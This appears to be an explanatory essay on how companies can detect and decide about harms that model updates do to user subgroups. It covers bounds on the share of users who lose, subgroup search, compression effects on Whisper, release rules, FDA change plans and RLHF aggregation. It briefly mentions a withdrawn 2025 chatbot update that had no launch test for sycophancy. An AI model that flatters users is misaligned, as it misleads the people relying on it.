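Take an outcome with two values, satisfied and dissatisfied. If *p*₀ is the share of users satisfied under the old model and *p*₁ the share satisfied under the new one, then:

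max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

The losers are the users who were satisfied with the old model but are dissatisfied with the new one. Their number is at least the fall in the number of satisfied users, or zero if satisfaction hasn't fallen. It is at most the number satisfied with the old model or the number dissatisfied with the new one, whichever is smaller.

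Suppose satisfaction rises from 70% to 75% of users. That could mean that 5% became satisfied and nobody became dissatisfied, or that 30% became satisfied and 25% became dissatisfied. The share who became dissatisfied can't be higher than 25%, because that is the total share dissatisfied under the new model.

A company can narrow the range if it knows something about its users from before the test, such as their language or how often they use the product. Kallus calculates the bounds separately for each kind of user and then averages them, weighting each kind by its size. With *X* for what the company knows about a user and E for the average over all users, the range becomes:

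E[max(0, *p*₀(*X*) − *p*₁(*X*))] ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ E[min(*p*₀(*X*), 1 − *p*₁(*X*))]

Now suppose the same overall rise, from 70% to 75%, conceals two groups:

| Users | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | 70% | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% of users | 70% | 48% | 22% | 52% |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 70% | 75% | 2.2% | 25% |

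At least 22% of the smaller group, or 2.2% of all users, must have lost, so the lower bound is now above zero. In the overall average, gains in the larger group had cancelled out this loss. The true figure may be higher, since gains can also cancel out losses within each group. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that the average effect within a subgroup is still only a comparison of two averages.

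Dividing users into two groups doesn't change the upper bound on the number of losers. In each group, as for all users together, the tighter limit is the number of people dissatisfied under the new model. These people make up 22% of the larger group and 52% of the smaller one, which is still 25% of all users.

The upper bound falls only when the company finds a group in which fewer people were satisfied before than are dissatisfied now. If satisfaction in the smaller group had instead gone from 30% to 48%, at most 30% of its members could have lost, and with the same overall figures the upper bound for all users would be 22.8%. People who were already dissatisfied can't lose on a two-valued measure, although their experience can still get worse.

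Similar bounds exist for outcomes with many levels, such as welfare scores. In the first row of the earlier example, where everyone starts at a welfare level of 20, a large A/B test would show exactly how many lost, because anyone below 20 after the change must have lost. Real users start at different levels, so a user at 15 may have lost 5 points or been at 15 all along. Like the majority criterion, the fraction negatively affected does not account for the size of a loss.

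### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private provider. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work, so a government might make the switch, especially if it also saved money. But some people who would have found work with a private counsellor might then stay unemployed.

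The overall employment rates alone gave a lower bound of zero on the size of this group. When Kallus also used what the researchers had recorded about each person before the experiment, the lower bound rose above zero by more than sampling error could explain, so the switch must harm somebody. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. However, the personal details weren't very informative, so they narrowed the range only somewhat.

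A lower bound above zero is strong evidence that some people lost, because errors in the analysis tend to make the bound too low. An analyst who misjudges which kinds of people lose on average mixes some winners in with the losers, which lowers the bound. The bound doesn't identify the individuals who lost, but Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people for whom the average effect was zero or negative. He also warns that the result applies only to the population in the experiment, so a company that tests a change on its most active users learns little about the rest.

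### Finding groups that nobody has named

The calculation for the smaller group depended on knowing which 10% of users to separate from the others, and often nobody knows that. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) presents a way to search for such groups. It compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, with a simple count of previous offences. Their accuracies were similar, at 66% and 64%, but their predictions differed for 32% of the 6,150 defendants.

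The search starts with a measure on which the two models might differ. Chouldechova and G'Sell used the racial gap in false alarms, or how much more often a model wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk than white defendants. The program checks whether the difference between the models varies with each recorded characteristic, such as age or sex. It splits the defendants by the characteristic that shows the clearest variation, then repeats this within each group. It stops when the groups get too small or no further split is statistically convincing, then removes splits that make no practical difference.

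The program found seven groups. Among young men, the racial gap was large under COMPAS and nearly zero under the count of previous offences, a difference the overall figures didn't show. A company could use the same search to find where a new model's errors have increased most, provided it has recorded the relevant characteristics.

Photographs and free text usually haven't been sorted into groups in advance, so Eyuboglu and colleagues use a program to find groups from the inputs. It converts each picture or question into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar items on which the update changed performance in the same way, and uses a language model to suggest a description of each cluster, such as "black and white photos". A person checks a sample of each cluster to see whether the description fits.

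They applied this to three image-recognition services and three language models. In the image services, they found 63 cases in which a service got significantly worse on some type of picture. Google's service improved overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at tagging people in black and white photos fell by 17.7 percentage points, which would matter to a newspaper with an old picture archive. Its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. EveryPixel, one of the three services, became slightly worse overall, so some of the 63 losses may not have been hidden by an overall improvement.

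The language models were harder to analyse. An update to OpenAI's GPT-3 improved its answers to 21.2% of questions and worsened its answers to 14%. Basketball questions showed the largest drop, but there were only 57 of them, too few to rule out chance. Even for images, the clusters accounted for only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the updates affected individual pictures, so a search that finds no affected group is weak evidence that there isn't one.

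### When a cheaper model is worse for some speakers

Companies often compress a model to cut its running costs, and check that its average performance holds up. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) tested how compression can affect different speakers. They took a transcription system that connects OpenAI's speech model Whisper to a language model, removed layers from Whisper and retrained the connecting component.

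Removing two of the 32 layers cut the overall word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, from 21.6% to 21.1%. For Black speakers, who already had the highest rate, the rate rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. No other group's rate rose significantly, and the rate for Native American speakers fell from 21.5% to 19.0%. A company looking only at the overall rate would have thought the new model was both cheaper to run and more accurate.

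Further cuts made everyone worse off, but not equally. With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. The average hid the harm only in the largest of the three versions of Whisper the researchers tested. In the two smaller versions, even the first cut raised the overall error rate, by 10.8 and 2.3 points, so a company would have seen a problem.

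The first rise for Black speakers is small, at 0.9 points, and the evidence for it is probably weaker than it looks. Kolluri and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if each of the roughly 26,000 recordings were independent, but the recordings come from only 593 people.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, found a much larger effect with a harsher method, setting half of the connection strengths in a later version of Whisper to zero. On the same collection of recordings, the error rate rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the extra time Black speakers need grows from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. On a separate collection, the gap between Indian and Canadian accents widened by 69%, so the pattern doesn't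 depend on one set of speakers.

When Ginjala and colleagues stored the smallest Whisper model's numbers in four bits each, the model more often produced runaway transcripts, which repeat phrases or grow far too long and are worse than a few wrong words. The share of such transcripts rose from 1.2% to 6.3% for speakers with a Yoruba accent and from 4.5% to 30.3% for those with a Kanuri accent, though the Kanuri figure comes from only 66 recordings. The largest model showed no significant increase for any accent.

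Compression doesn't always widen the gap. In 21 of 27 comparisons, Ginjala and colleagues found narrower gaps in models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. But the gap, measured as a ratio of error rates, can narrow even when both groups are worse off. In one four-bit model, it narrowed as the error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African ones.

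How much compression hurts a model's performance in a given language depends largely on the compression method and the size of the model. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested compressed models on 55 languages. With one four-bit method, a small Llama model lost 0.3 points on an automatic quality score when translating from French into English, and 9.7 points when translating from Malayalam. The score isn't calibrated across languages, so the ratio between these losses isn't meaningful, but a drop of nearly ten points is substantial. The larger models rarely lost more than one point. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression hurt other languages more than English, but found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training text.

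One possible cause is that many compression methods use sample text, often in English, to decide which numbers to store most precisely. When Marie and Fujita used Bengali samples instead, translation quality barely changed in a four-bit model but improved for Bengali in a two-bit one. So the choice of sample text seems to matter mainly when compression is extreme, and can't explain the large Malayalam loss at four bits.

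### Small groups, missing data and false alarms

Kolluri and colleagues drew conclusions only about groups with at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of audio. This threshold is statistically sensible, but it excludes the smallest groups from their conclusions.

When groups are small, it can be unclear which one is worst served. Suppose 70% of a group of 40 users are satisfied, and 72% of a group of 4,000 are. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an optimistic and a pessimistic way of allowing for sampling error. Its formulas give a range of about 58% to 82% for the small group and 71% to 73% for the large one. The small group looks worse off under the pessimistic method, which compares the bottoms of the ranges, but the large group looks worse off under the optimistic method, which compares the tops.

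Companies often don't know which users belong to which group. Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, lets speakers choose whether to report their accent. Of the 16,398 English clips that Ginjala and colleagues used, only about 2,600 belonged to a labelled accent group with at least 50 clips. Speakers who report their accent may also differ from those who don't.

Collecting more data would help, but it would reduce users' privacy. To check whether a change harms people with psychosis, for example, a company has to ask users about their mental health or infer it from their conversations, and many users wouldn't want either. Clustering by type of question avoids labelling people, but a person or program still has to read the questions. Publishing results for very small groups can also expose individuals, since an average over three people reveals a lot about each of them.

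Finally, a company that checks enough groups will find losses that aren't real. If it tests 100 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect about five false alarms even if the change harmed nobody. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Eyuboglu and colleagues used it, as did Chouldechova and G'Sell.

The correction also makes real losses harder to detect, which suits a company that wants to launch. The rise in errors for Black speakers after the first cut to Whisper had a p-value of 0.009, which means that chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 110 tries. That meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but not the threshold of about 0.007 that the correction would set for seven ethnic groups. Kolluri and colleagues had a good reason not to apply the correction, because they had decided before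 the analysis to focus on whichever group had the highest error rate.

A company can do the same for groups it already worries about. To find others, it can search half of its data for groups that may be worse off, then test only those groups on the other half. This keeps the number of tests low, but each step includes only half as many people from each group, which is a serious drawback when the group is small.

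## User acceptance tests and the decision to release

A company that knows who loses from a change still has to decide whether to release it. In ordinary software projects, the last check before release is often a *user acceptance test*, in which intended users or their representatives try the system to see whether it meets criteria agreed beforehand.

### What a pass means

Suppose a hospital orders a new billing system. The hospital and the supplier write down what the system must do and turn each requirement into a task with an expected result. For example, when a clerk cancels a charge, the patient's balance should fall by that amount. The clerks who will use the system then carry out the tasks, because programmers tend to test what they built rather than what the clerks need. The supplier fixes any failures, and the clerks repeat the tasks that failed. Once every essential task succeeds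 and only minor faults remain, a manager signs to accept the system.

In its 1990 glossary of software terms, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined acceptance testing as testing to determine whether a system meets its criteria and to let the customer decide whether to accept it. The manager's signature therefore records both a finding about the system and a decision the manager is entitled to make.

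The finding is less certain when the system is a learned model. If the billing system cancels a charge correctly once, it will almost certainly do so again under the same conditions. A chatbot may answer a question well once and badly the next time, and nobody expects it to be right every time. The criterion therefore has to be a rate, such as correct answers to 90% of questions. The testers' questions are also only a sample, so a model that makes no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen test cases could still have a true serious error rate close to 1%.

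Models are also harder to repair. A programmer can usually correct one billing rule without changing the rest of the system, but retraining a model to fix one failure can cause negative flips elsewhere, so the company has to repeat the whole test. An overall rate, such as a flip rate, doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same few users.

### Evidence and consent

Hospital managers can accept a billing system on the hospital's behalf because signing contracts is part of their job. Users who test a company's new chatbot can say whether they like it, but nobody has appointed them to agree to anything for the other users.

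People sometimes consent for others. Parents consent for young children, but they have a duty to act for their child. A trade union can accept a pay offer that some of its members voted against, but those members joined a body that negotiates for them, and they can vote out its leaders. Testers have no duty to act for other users, and other users can't remove them. In an A/B test, the testers often haven't consented for themselves either, since the company assigns them at random and need not tell them.

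A company might reply that every user accepted terms of service that let it change the product. If that acceptance were enough to justify a release, it would also justify releasing a model that every tester hated, and the test would add nothing to the justification. A better reply is that the testers' answers are evidence of what other users would agree to if asked. But they are good evidence only about users who resemble the testers, and the users who lose from a change are the most likely to have answered differently.

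Getting proper consent from testers can also make the evidence worse. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model and give feedback before launch. These testers at least choose to take the risk, but they are probably not the people who depend most on the old model.

### How the choice of testers decides the result

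Acceptance tests often use small panels. If a group makes up 2% of users, a panel of 20 randomly chosen users has a two-in-three chance of including no one from that group.

Even a large A/B test can miss harm to a small group. With 1,000 testers on each model, about 20 on each would belong to the group. Suppose the new model cuts the share of satisfied members from 70% to 50%. On average, 14 members would be satisfied with the old model and 10 with the new one. Chance could easily produce a gap of four people, and a standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time.

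The number of members the company needs on each model is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares satisfied under the old and new models, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 91 members on each model. To get that many by random assignment, the company needs about 4,550 testers on each model. If it recruits members directly, it needs 182 people in total.

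Detecting a smaller loss takes far more testers, because the formula divides by the square of the loss. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes 354 members on each model, or 17,700 randomly chosen testers. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can find that many in an afternoon, so it has little excuse for missing such a loss in a group it can identify. A hospital usually has to recruit members of the group directly.

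Even a large sample can reverse the result if it is unrepresentative. In the earlier example, a change raised welfare by 1 point for each of 900 users and lowered it by 12 points for each of 100 users, so mean welfare fell by 0.3 points. If the users made worse off were 5% of the testers instead of 10%, the company would measure a mean gain of 0.35 points and release the model.

### Who chooses the criteria

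Testers can also shape the result by choosing what to measure. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 crowdworkers in the United States to compare models that predict which job applicants an employer will hire. Each participant saw ten applicants' race, level of expertise and hiring outcome, along with two models' predictions, and picked the model they thought was better. They did this twenty times with different pairs of models.

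The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to seven measures. Four measured performance, including *precision* (the share of applicants predicted to be hired who were hired) and *specificity* (the share of applicants not hired whom the model classified correctly). Three measured fairness, including *disparate impact*, which compares how often Black and white applicants receive a favourable prediction.

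The researchers then grouped participants with similar weights. The 89% of participants in two of the clusters cared only about performance, though one cluster favoured precision and the other specificity. The remaining 11% fell into three small clusters with definite views on fairness. The 29 people in one of these played down two of the fairness measures. Only 63 participants (7.5%) were in a cluster that favoured any fairness measure.

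If people like the participants voted on release criteria, every fairness measure would lose heavily. About 46% of panels of ten drawn at random from the participants would include nobody from the two clusters that favoured a fairness measure. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging preferences could marginalise minorities, and recommend recruiting a more varied set of evaluators.

The 89% figure is shaky. The models were imaginary, and those in each pair disagreed about only two of the ten applicants. Twenty choices are too few to estimate seven weights well, especially when the measures overlap. Nearly 95% of participants had built a machine-learning model, which makes them unusual job-seekers, and none stood to lose a job. So the study is weak evidence that most people are indifferent to discrimination, though it more strongly supports the conclusion that a company can consult hundreds of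 people and still end up with criteria that leave discrimination out.

### Four release rules

After the test, the company needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. It might use one of these:

- *Average threshold:* release the model if the testers' mean outcome improves.
- *Majority of testers:* release it if more testers prefer the new model than the old.
- *Group limit:* release it only if no named group loses more than a set amount, called the *non-inferiority margin*.
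- *Veto:* block it if the test reveals a specified harm, however many people gain.

The table applies them to the four changes in the earlier example, where everyone starts at a welfare level of 20. It assumes that the company tests everyone, that the losers form a named group, that the group limit is a mean loss of 2 points, and that the veto applies if anyone falls below 10.

| Change | Average threshold | Majority of testers | Group limit | Veto |
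|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 5 | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 8 | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 12 | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 400 gain 5, 600 lose 1 | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

None of the changes gets the same result under all four rules. The first two rules apply the satisfaction and majority criteria to the testers, and have the same weaknesses as those criteria.

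A group limit protects only the groups on the company's list. If the 100 losers in the first row were spread evenly across the named groups, every group's mean would rise by 0.4 and the rule would allow the change. A veto covers only harms that somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. A veto also needs a comparison with the old model. Among millions of users, almost any chatbot will be involved in some serious harm, so a company that blocked every model with a single bad case would block even one that halved the old model's rate of serious harm.

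### Proving that a loss is small

The effect of the group limit depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Under an ordinary test, the company releases the model unless it finds statistically significant evidence that a group is worse off. This rewards a company for testing too few members of the group. With 20 members testing each model, it would miss a fall from 70% to 50% about three times in four.

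A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that any loss to the group is acceptably small. Medical researchers use it for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and only need to be nearly as good. The company sets the largest acceptable loss in the group's satisfaction and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change. The model passes only if every value in the interval is better than that limit. If the limit is a loss of 10 percentage points and the interval runs from a loss of 7 to a gain of 5, the model passes. If the interval runs from a loss of 13 to a gain of 15, it fails, even though the group's satisfaction rose slightly on average.

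Testing too few people now lowers the new model's chance of passing. Suppose 70% of the group are satisfied with each model, so the change does them no harm. With 20 members on each model, the interval extends about 28 points either side of the measured difference, and the new model has about a 10% chance of passing. With 330 members on each, the chance is 80%. A company that wants to launch therefore has a strong reason to recruit people from small groups.

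Someone still has to choose the margin. With a 10-point margin, a model can pass even if it reduces a group's satisfaction from 70% to 61%, provided the sample is large enough. Small approved losses can also add up over successive changes. With a 5-point margin, the company needs about 1,320 members on each model to have the same 80% chance of passing.

Strict limits also block changes that harm nobody. If the company tests ten separate groups and a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing in each, its chance of passing in all ten is only about 11%. To raise that chance to 80% with a margin of 10 points, the company needs about 660 members of every group on each model.

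A group limit can also stop a change that would help another minority. When Kolluri and colleagues removed two layers from a speech-recognition model, errors fell for Native American speakers but rose slightly for Black speakers. A rule against any rise in any group's errors would have denied Native American speakers the improvement. There is a good argument for blocking this change anyway, because Black speakers already had the highest error rate. But the rule would also block a change that helped the worst-served group and slightly raised errors for a better-served one, because it depends only on whether any group does worse than before.

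### Stopping a test that harms some testers

Testers are the first people a bad model harms, so a company also needs a rule for ending a test early. Clinical trials and A/B tests often have planned checkpoints where a statistical test determines whether the evidence of harm is strong enough to stop. The threshold is usually stricter than it would be for a single check, because each additional check raises the risk of a false alarm.

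These tests usually measure the average effect on all participants. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one checkpoint halfway through. The treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on anyone else. When the minority made up 10% of participants, the trial stopped early less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was one standard deviation. Harm of that size leaves a typical member of the minority worse off than about 84% of untreated people.

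Testing the minority separately would almost always have revealed this harm. By the checkpoint, about 100 members of the minority had taken part, and half of them had received the treatment. The same test, applied only to this group, would have stopped the trial more than 99% of the time.

Investigators usually don't know in advance which participants to monitor for harm, so Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH. At each checkpoint, it estimates how likely the treatment is to harm each participant, using recorded characteristics such as age or type of device. The estimate excludes the participant's own result so that one person's bad luck isn't mistaken for harm. CLASH then gives the people most at risk more weight in the investigators' chosen stopping test. In simulations with 4,000 participants and a harmed minority of 12.5%, it stopped harmful trials much more often than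 the usual tests, without stopping harmless ones more often. It worked less well with samples of about 200 people or with hundreds of recorded characteristics.

The researchers also applied CLASH to a technology company's 2022 A/B test of a software update, with 500,000 users in eight regions. The update made the experience much worse in one region, slightly worse in three, and better in two, with no clear difference in the other two. With a checkpoint after every 20,000 users, CLASH would have stopped the test at 40,000 users and the usual method at 60,000. The earlier stop would have spared about 10,000 people the update. The gain is modest because the harm was widespread enough for the usual method to detect it too.

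Stopping the test everywhere would have deprived the last two regions of an improvement. Adam and colleagues leave this decision to people. They suggest investigators might stop a trial for everyone if the treatment is killing some patients, but only for the affected group if an app is merely slow to start. If a drug that may cure cancer gives some people headaches, investigators might not stop the trial at all.

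### An official rule for updating medical models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to create a procedure for these choices. Manufacturers must normally submit a medical device for a new review before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the FDA reviews planned changes to an AI model in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without another submission. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, replacing its December 2024 version.

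Both versions call for a description of each planned change, the method for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its effects. The changes must be specific. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, give the example of a patient monitor whose manufacturer could use a plan to retrain the model so that it raised fewer false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction.

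In the 2024 version, the FDA asks manufacturers to set the study design, measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests before the update. The test data should be separate from the training data and representative of the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, including people who belong to several minorities. Manufacturers should also compare the updated device with both the original and the latest version to catch a slow decline.

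The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate and how they will keep a gain on one measure from causing an unacceptable loss on another. But it doesn't set a non-inferiority margin for any group. The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the agency judges them device by device, so a small group's protection depends on what the two agree on. Brown and Szewczyk, summarizing the August 2025 version, add that manufacturers should monitor performance in subpopulations after release and plan when to go back to an earlier version of the device.

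Under the 2024 version, a manufacturer whose update fails its criteria should record the failure and leave the device as it is. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, it will probably need a new review to make the change, and Brown and Szewczyk describe the same consequence under the current version. The guidance is not binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device can be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

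A manufacturer with an authorised plan can't decide afterwards that a failed criterion was unimportant. This is much stricter than OpenAI's procedure in April 2025, when the company weighed its testers' doubts against good A/B results only after seeing both. The plan deals less with consent. The FDA wants manufacturers to tell users about updates, and in 2024 it asked whether users would be able to read about an update first or opt out, but it required neither. Many of those users are clinicians, whose patients have no say in the update.

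The procedure suits changes that a manufacturer can list and test in advance, but listing and testing them is difficult for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency plans to draft advice on such devices by the autumn of 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also hopes to finish its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, which has been a draft since January 2025. Other countries may follow the FDA's approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

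## How many users' preferences are combined into one ranking

A release rule combines people's preferences after a new model exists, but a company that trains on feedback has already combined them during training. It turns thousands of people's choices into a single set of scores and trains the model to score well. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

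### From choices to scores

First, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

Second, the company fits one reward model to everybody's choices. It usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which a reply's chance of winning depends on how far its score is above the other reply's:

P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Here *r*(*x*) is the score of reply *x*. Replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time. The fitting program finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In effect, it treats all the choices as coming from one slightly erratic person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical" user. If *x* wins 60% of its comparisons with *y*, the scores are the same whether 60% of people firmly prefer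 *x* or everybody slightly prefers it.

Third, the company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. In the ideal case, the trained model gives reply *x* with a probability proportional to:

π₀(*x*) × exp(λ*r*(*x*))

π₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability of giving *x*, and λ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer *x*, 40% prefer *y*, and the starting model gives each reply half the time. If λ is 1, the trained model gives *x* 60% of the time. If λ is 10, it gives *x* 98% of the time, and the reply that 40% of people preferred almost disappears. The starting model matters too, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows. If it already gave *x* 90% of the time, even a λ of 1 would raise that to 93%, although only 60% of people prefer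 *x*.

Some disagreement can be lost before the fitting starts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair compared and discard the split as noise. A 60–40 split then looks the same in the data as unanimity.

### Majority rule, Borda scores and maximal lotteries

Suppose 100 users rank three models. Sixty of them rank the models A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

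*Majority rule* compares two options at a time and favours the one that more people prefer. Model A beats each of the other two by 60 to 40.

The *Borda score* is the share of its comparisons that an option wins, here with every pair compared equally often:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

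Borda therefore chooses B, which nobody puts last, over A, which forty people put last. Borda tends to favor compromises that most people find acceptable.

A *maximal lottery* picks an option at random, using probabilities that no rival can beat on average. The margin of *x* over *y* is:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = P(*x* beats *y*) − P(*y* beats *x*)

A lottery is maximal if its expected margin is at least zero against every other option or lottery. In the example, the maximal lottery always picks A because A beats every other option. The choice becomes random when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The maximal lottery then gives each model a one-in-three chance.

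If a company compares only an old model and a new one, all three methods choose whichever wins more than half of the comparisons. They can choose different replies during training, when there are many possible replies to compare.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

Standard RLHF is closest to Borda. Gölz and colleagues study a simplified setting in which the company has unlimited comparisons, draws both replies in each pair independently from the same source, and can give every reply whatever score fits best. The fitting program stops when no adjustment to any score would make the recorded choices more probable. At that point, the average win rate that the scores predict for each reply equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score:

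Borda(*x*) = average over *y* of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

The right-hand side rises with *r*(*x*), so a reply with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score. With no penalty for diverging from the starting model, RLHF would assign all probability to the Borda winner, model B in the example.

That result seems good for the forty users who dislike A, but it depends on which models the company chose to compare. Without model C, which nobody prefers to B, A would win by 60 to 40. Adding three near-copies of A would also put A ahead of B, with a Borda score of 54% to B's 52%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

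Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because the same internal parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score *y* above *x* even when every rater prefers *x*, which Borda would never do.

### How pooled choices hide a large loss

In the running example, 1,000 users start at a welfare level of 20 and a new model helps some and harms others. Suppose a user whose welfare would change by *d* picks the new model with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d*)). Someone who gains 1 point picks it 73.1% of the time, someone who loses 5 picks it 0.67% of the time, and someone who loses 12 almost never does. The new model's share of all comparisons is then:

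- *If 100 users lose 5:* 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.0067 = 65.9%
- *If 100 users lose 12:* 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000006 = 65.8%

The mean effect has gone from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 0.3, but the win rate has barely changed. A user who loses 5 points already rejects the new model more than 99% of the time, so a bigger loss can hardly change the win rate.

How much the choices reveal depends on how erratically people choose. The table also shows a case where the formula uses *d* ÷ 10, which makes choices much more erratic, and a case where people never make a mistake.

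| Change | Mean change | Win rate, erratic choices (*d* ÷ 10) | Win rate, formula above (*d*) | Win rate, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 5 | +0.4 | 51.0% | 65.9% | 90% |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 8 | +0.1 | 50.3% | 65.8% | 90% |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 12 | −0.3 | 49.6% | 65.8% | 90% |
| 400 gain 5, 600 lose 1 | +1.4 | 53.4% | 55.9% | 40% |

When people never make mistakes, the win rate is the share of people who prefer the new model, so the company is applying the majority criterion. When they choose very erratically, the win rates put the four changes in the same order as the mean effects and fall below 50% only when the mean effect is negative. This happens because the curve in the choice formula is almost straight near zero, so a loss of 12 lowers a person's chance of picking the new model much more than a loss of 5. Reliable raters therefore give the company less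 information about the size of gains and losses than erratic raters do.

With the original formula, the pooled win rate matches neither criterion. In the last row, the new model wins 55.9% of comparisons even though 60% of users are better off with the old one. Those users' preference is slight, so they often pick the new one anyway. Of the four changes, this one has by far the largest mean gain but the lowest win rate.

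### How far the average can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure how much this loss of information can lower average welfare. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users pick the option they value more. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

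Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 5% of users value option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95% value *a* at 0 and everything else at about 0.02. Option *a* has an average utility of 0.05, two and a half times that of any other option. But the majority's weak preference against *a* cancels out the minority's strong preference for it, so every option wins half of its comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish *a* from the other options, and the minority with the most at stake loses as a result.

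From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. The limit still applies with more comparisons per user, for any method that rarely picks an option that loses to all the others.

Maximal lotteries reach this limit exactly, and so does *Nash learning from human feedback*, which uses the same idea in training. Its method replaces the single score with a search for a model whose replies would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model that stays equally close to the starting model.

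Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model, its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the company chooses the two replies in each pair in a correlated way, distortion may have no upper bound.

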